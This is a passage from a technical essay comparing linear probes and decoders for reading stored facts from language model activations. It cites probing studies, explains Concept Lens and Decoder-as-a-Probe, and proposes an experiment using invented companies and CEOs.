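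The better a linear probe could read the original answers before fine-tuning, the better the new relation generalised. Across 70 relations, the correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of 11 models. It was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for the model's accuracy on the original relation, the numbers of answers and training subjects, and how often the subjects appear in a large text collection. The model's accuracy on the original relation was a weaker predictor (0.63 to 0.74). A model can therefore state a fact reliably and still make little use of it when learning something new.

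The fine-tuned models' errors also matched the original probe's top answers more often than the original model's. If a fine-tuned model answered "zebra" for Munich, Mehri and Schütze translated this back to Asia and checked whether Asia was among the probe's top three answers. The probe's top three included 21.5% of the errors, compared with 11.5% for the original model's top three. When they shuffled the errors among subjects, the figures were 8.8% and 7.3%.

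The correlation is less surprising given that, in both tasks, training has to use a limited number of labelled examples to find a rule that groups subjects by their original answers. The study doesn't show that making a relation more linear would improve later learning, because Mehri and Schütze did not change how the original facts were stored. It also excluded one-to-one relations such as company CEOs, because each relation needed at least five answers with at least five subjects each.

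### Letting the model propose answers

A language model can write candidates for a probe to rank, which removes the need for a list prepared in advance, though the gain in *Inside-Out* was small. The model's omissions set a limit:

accuracy = coverage × share of covered questions on which the probe ranks a right answer first

Coverage is the share of questions for which at least one of the model's proposed answers is right. Even a perfect probe's accuracy can't exceed coverage, and random sampling finds unlikely answers slowly. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 1 in 1,000, 1,000 samples will miss it 37% of the time, and at 1 in 10,000 that rises to 90%.

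Candidates could instead come from the activation. The Jacobian lens, described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, lists the tokens that an activation makes a model more likely to output, immediately or later. It uses one matrix per layer, which averages the model's derivatives over 1,000 prompts. It needs no labels. In its basic form, it handles only single tokens, so "black hole" might show up as "black".

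Concept Lens, the method in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, turns such clues into complete phrases:

1. It takes high-ranking tokens from the lens as possible first words.
2. The model reads the original text and completes each token into a phrase, such as "black hole".
3. For each phrase, the model reads a new prompt that mentions it and then states that Paris is the capital of France. The activations over that unrelated statement supply a vector for the phrase.
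4. The method ranks the phrases by how closely their vectors match the original activation, after mapping both through the lens.

The test used 2,400 prompts that hinted at a concept without naming it. With an improved version of the lens, the right phrase was among the candidates for 61.7% of prompts, averaged over five models, and reached the top ten for 54.5%. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, it reached the top ten for about 90% of prompts. Most failures therefore came from missing candidates rather than poor ranking. In a separate test, the models completed about 90% of the phrases correctly when given the first token, so finding that token is probably the hard part.

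These scores are somewhat generous because a phrase only had to reach the top ten at one of many layers. The model also has the original text when it proposes phrases, so some candidates may come from the text alone. Still, the method shows that a ranking readout can work well on phrases nobody listed in advance, as long as the model proposes them.

### When a probe becomes a decoder

We could close the remaining gap by giving the probe the question, some nonlinear layers and the ability to write one token at a time, but this would arguably make it a decoder. How many of these additions does open-ended reading require?

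The question can't simply be an extra input to a linear probe. If q is a vector for the question, a linear readout of both inputs computes

Wh + Vq + b

The probe's outputs for two subjects with activations h and h′ differ by W(h − h′), whatever the question is. If this difference favours "trumpet" for Davis and "guitar" for Stevens, it will do so even when we ask where they were born. W has to depend on the question, either through a separate matrix for each relation or through a nonlinear step such as the MLP in the theory of Ravfogel and colleagues.

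A decoder can supply the separate matrices. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that answer questions about images. The method fixes a question, such as which word best describes an object's colour, and averages the language model's slopes over a small set of images. This gives a linear map from image vectors to the vocabulary, much like an LRE. Repeating the process with a new question gives a new map without any labels.

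They then tested the maps on concepts that were absent from those images. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

| Attribute | Linear map | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 51.2 | 72.1 |
| Material | 65.8 | 77.4 |
| Shape | 53.9 | 63.4 |
| Activity | 42.3 | 64.6 |
| Object name | 24.3 | 28.5 |

The linear maps kept between about 65% and 85% of the full model's accuracy on unseen answers. The gap could be much larger for facts recalled from memory, such as the name of a company's CEO, than for a colour that is visible in the image. The open-ended version might also produce off-topic answers, such as "taxi" for a question about colour, so de Senneville and colleagues restricted the output to the 200 words that the model ranked as most plausible for the question.

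Answers with several tokens create a different problem. Suppose one linear map predicts the first token of a name and another predicts the second. For a founder of Google, the first map scores "Larry" and "Sergey" equally, and the second scores "Page" and "Brin" equally. If we choose the two tokens separately, half of the results will be "Larry Brin" or "Sergey Page". To avoid this, we have to make the second choice depend on the first, as a language model does when it generates text.

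We can reasonably call a readout a linear probe if its scores are linear in the activation for any fixed question. By this definition, an LRE and the maps of de Senneville and colleagues are linear probes. Propositional probes are not, because they multiply activations together, though they are much simpler than a language model. A readout that feeds its own tokens back through nonlinear layers is a decoder, even if its developers call it a probe.

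Whether a method is called a probe or a decoder matters little to someone who only wants the right answer, but a decoder gives up several of a probe's advantages, including how little computation it needs. For Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar probe needs about 4,000 multiplications per reading. A vector readout that scores the whole vocabulary needs about 540 million, and generating one token with the full model takes about 8 billion. Preparation time can differ even more. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* reports that training a phrase decoder for a single layer takes 2,000 to 4,000 hours on an A100 processor, whereas adapting Concept Lens to 52 layers took 0.1 hours once a token lens was available.

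A decoder is also harder to interpret than a scalar probe, which is a single direction that researchers can inspect, add to an activation or remove from it. A decoder has billions of weights and may supply the fact itself instead of reading it from the activation, so researchers need to check its answers with the attribution controls that compare taught and untaught models.

### An experiment that could decide the question

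No study has yet compared linear probes and decoders on recalled facts with new subjects and new answers while giving both methods equal training. The following experiment would do so.

1. **Facts.** Invent 20,000 companies. Give each a country and an industry from short lists, and a CEO whose full name belongs to no other company.
2. **Models.** Train one copy of a language model on five differently worded and ordered texts about each company. Train a second copy on one fixed text per company, and leave a third untaught.
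3. **Splits.** Use 16,000 companies for training the readouts, 2,000 for choosing layers and settings, and 2,000 for the final test. In half of the test companies, the CEO's name should consist of familiar parts in a new combination. In the other half, its tokens should appear in no training answer.
4. **Readouts.** From the activation at the end of the company's name, train a classifier, a set of linear maps to output vectors with one map per token of the answer, and an activation decoder. Also fine-tune the taught model to answer questions directly. All four receive the same labels and the same computing budget for tuning.
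5. **Tasks.** Test whether each method can verify a stated fact, select the answer from 20 plausible candidates, and produce it without a list. For the last task, also let the taught model propose names and a probe rank them, and report coverage separately.

The decoder should start from the untaught copy, so its weights can't contain the CEOs in the test. The baselines are the most common answer, a probe on the name's initial token vectors, a probe with shuffled labels, and every readout applied to the untaught copy.

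One training run isn't enough. In its probing experiments, *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) drew new training and test sets eight times, refitted the probe each time, and reported the mean and standard deviation. We should do the same here, and repeat the whole procedure on at least three separately trained copies of the model, because facts may be easier to read in some copies than in others. We should also publish the result of every run.

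The experiment also needs a definition of "equal" before it starts. A lack of a significant difference is not enough, since a small test can miss a large gap. We could require the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy to lie entirely within 3 percentage points of zero. If two methods disagree about which questions they get right on 20% of 2,000 questions, the standard error of the difference is about

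√(0.20 / 2,000) = 0.01

or one point, so the interval extends about two points either way. That is narrow enough to establish equality if the true difference is close to zero, although the variation between runs will widen it.

The two sides predict different results for producing answers:

| Test | If linear probes can match decoders | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Country and industry | About equal | About equal |
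| CEOs with familiar name parts | About equal | Decoder ahead |
| CEOs with new name parts | About equal | Decoder far ahead, linear maps near zero |
| More training companies | Any remaining gap closes | The gap levels off |

The classifier should score zero on CEOs in either case, so it is a useful check on the split. On the copy trained on fixed texts, every readout may fail even though the model can recite those texts. That would mean the fact isn't available in the activations at the company's name, and would not be evidence against linear probes in particular.

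The near-perfect readouts of random facts suggest that linear maps can handle new answers when a model stores them in a regular form and there are enough examples. But the poor results for CEOs in GPT-J suggest that large models trained on ordinary text don't store all their facts that way. If the linear maps succeed only on the copy trained on varied texts, both findings could be right, and the training text would explain much of the difference.
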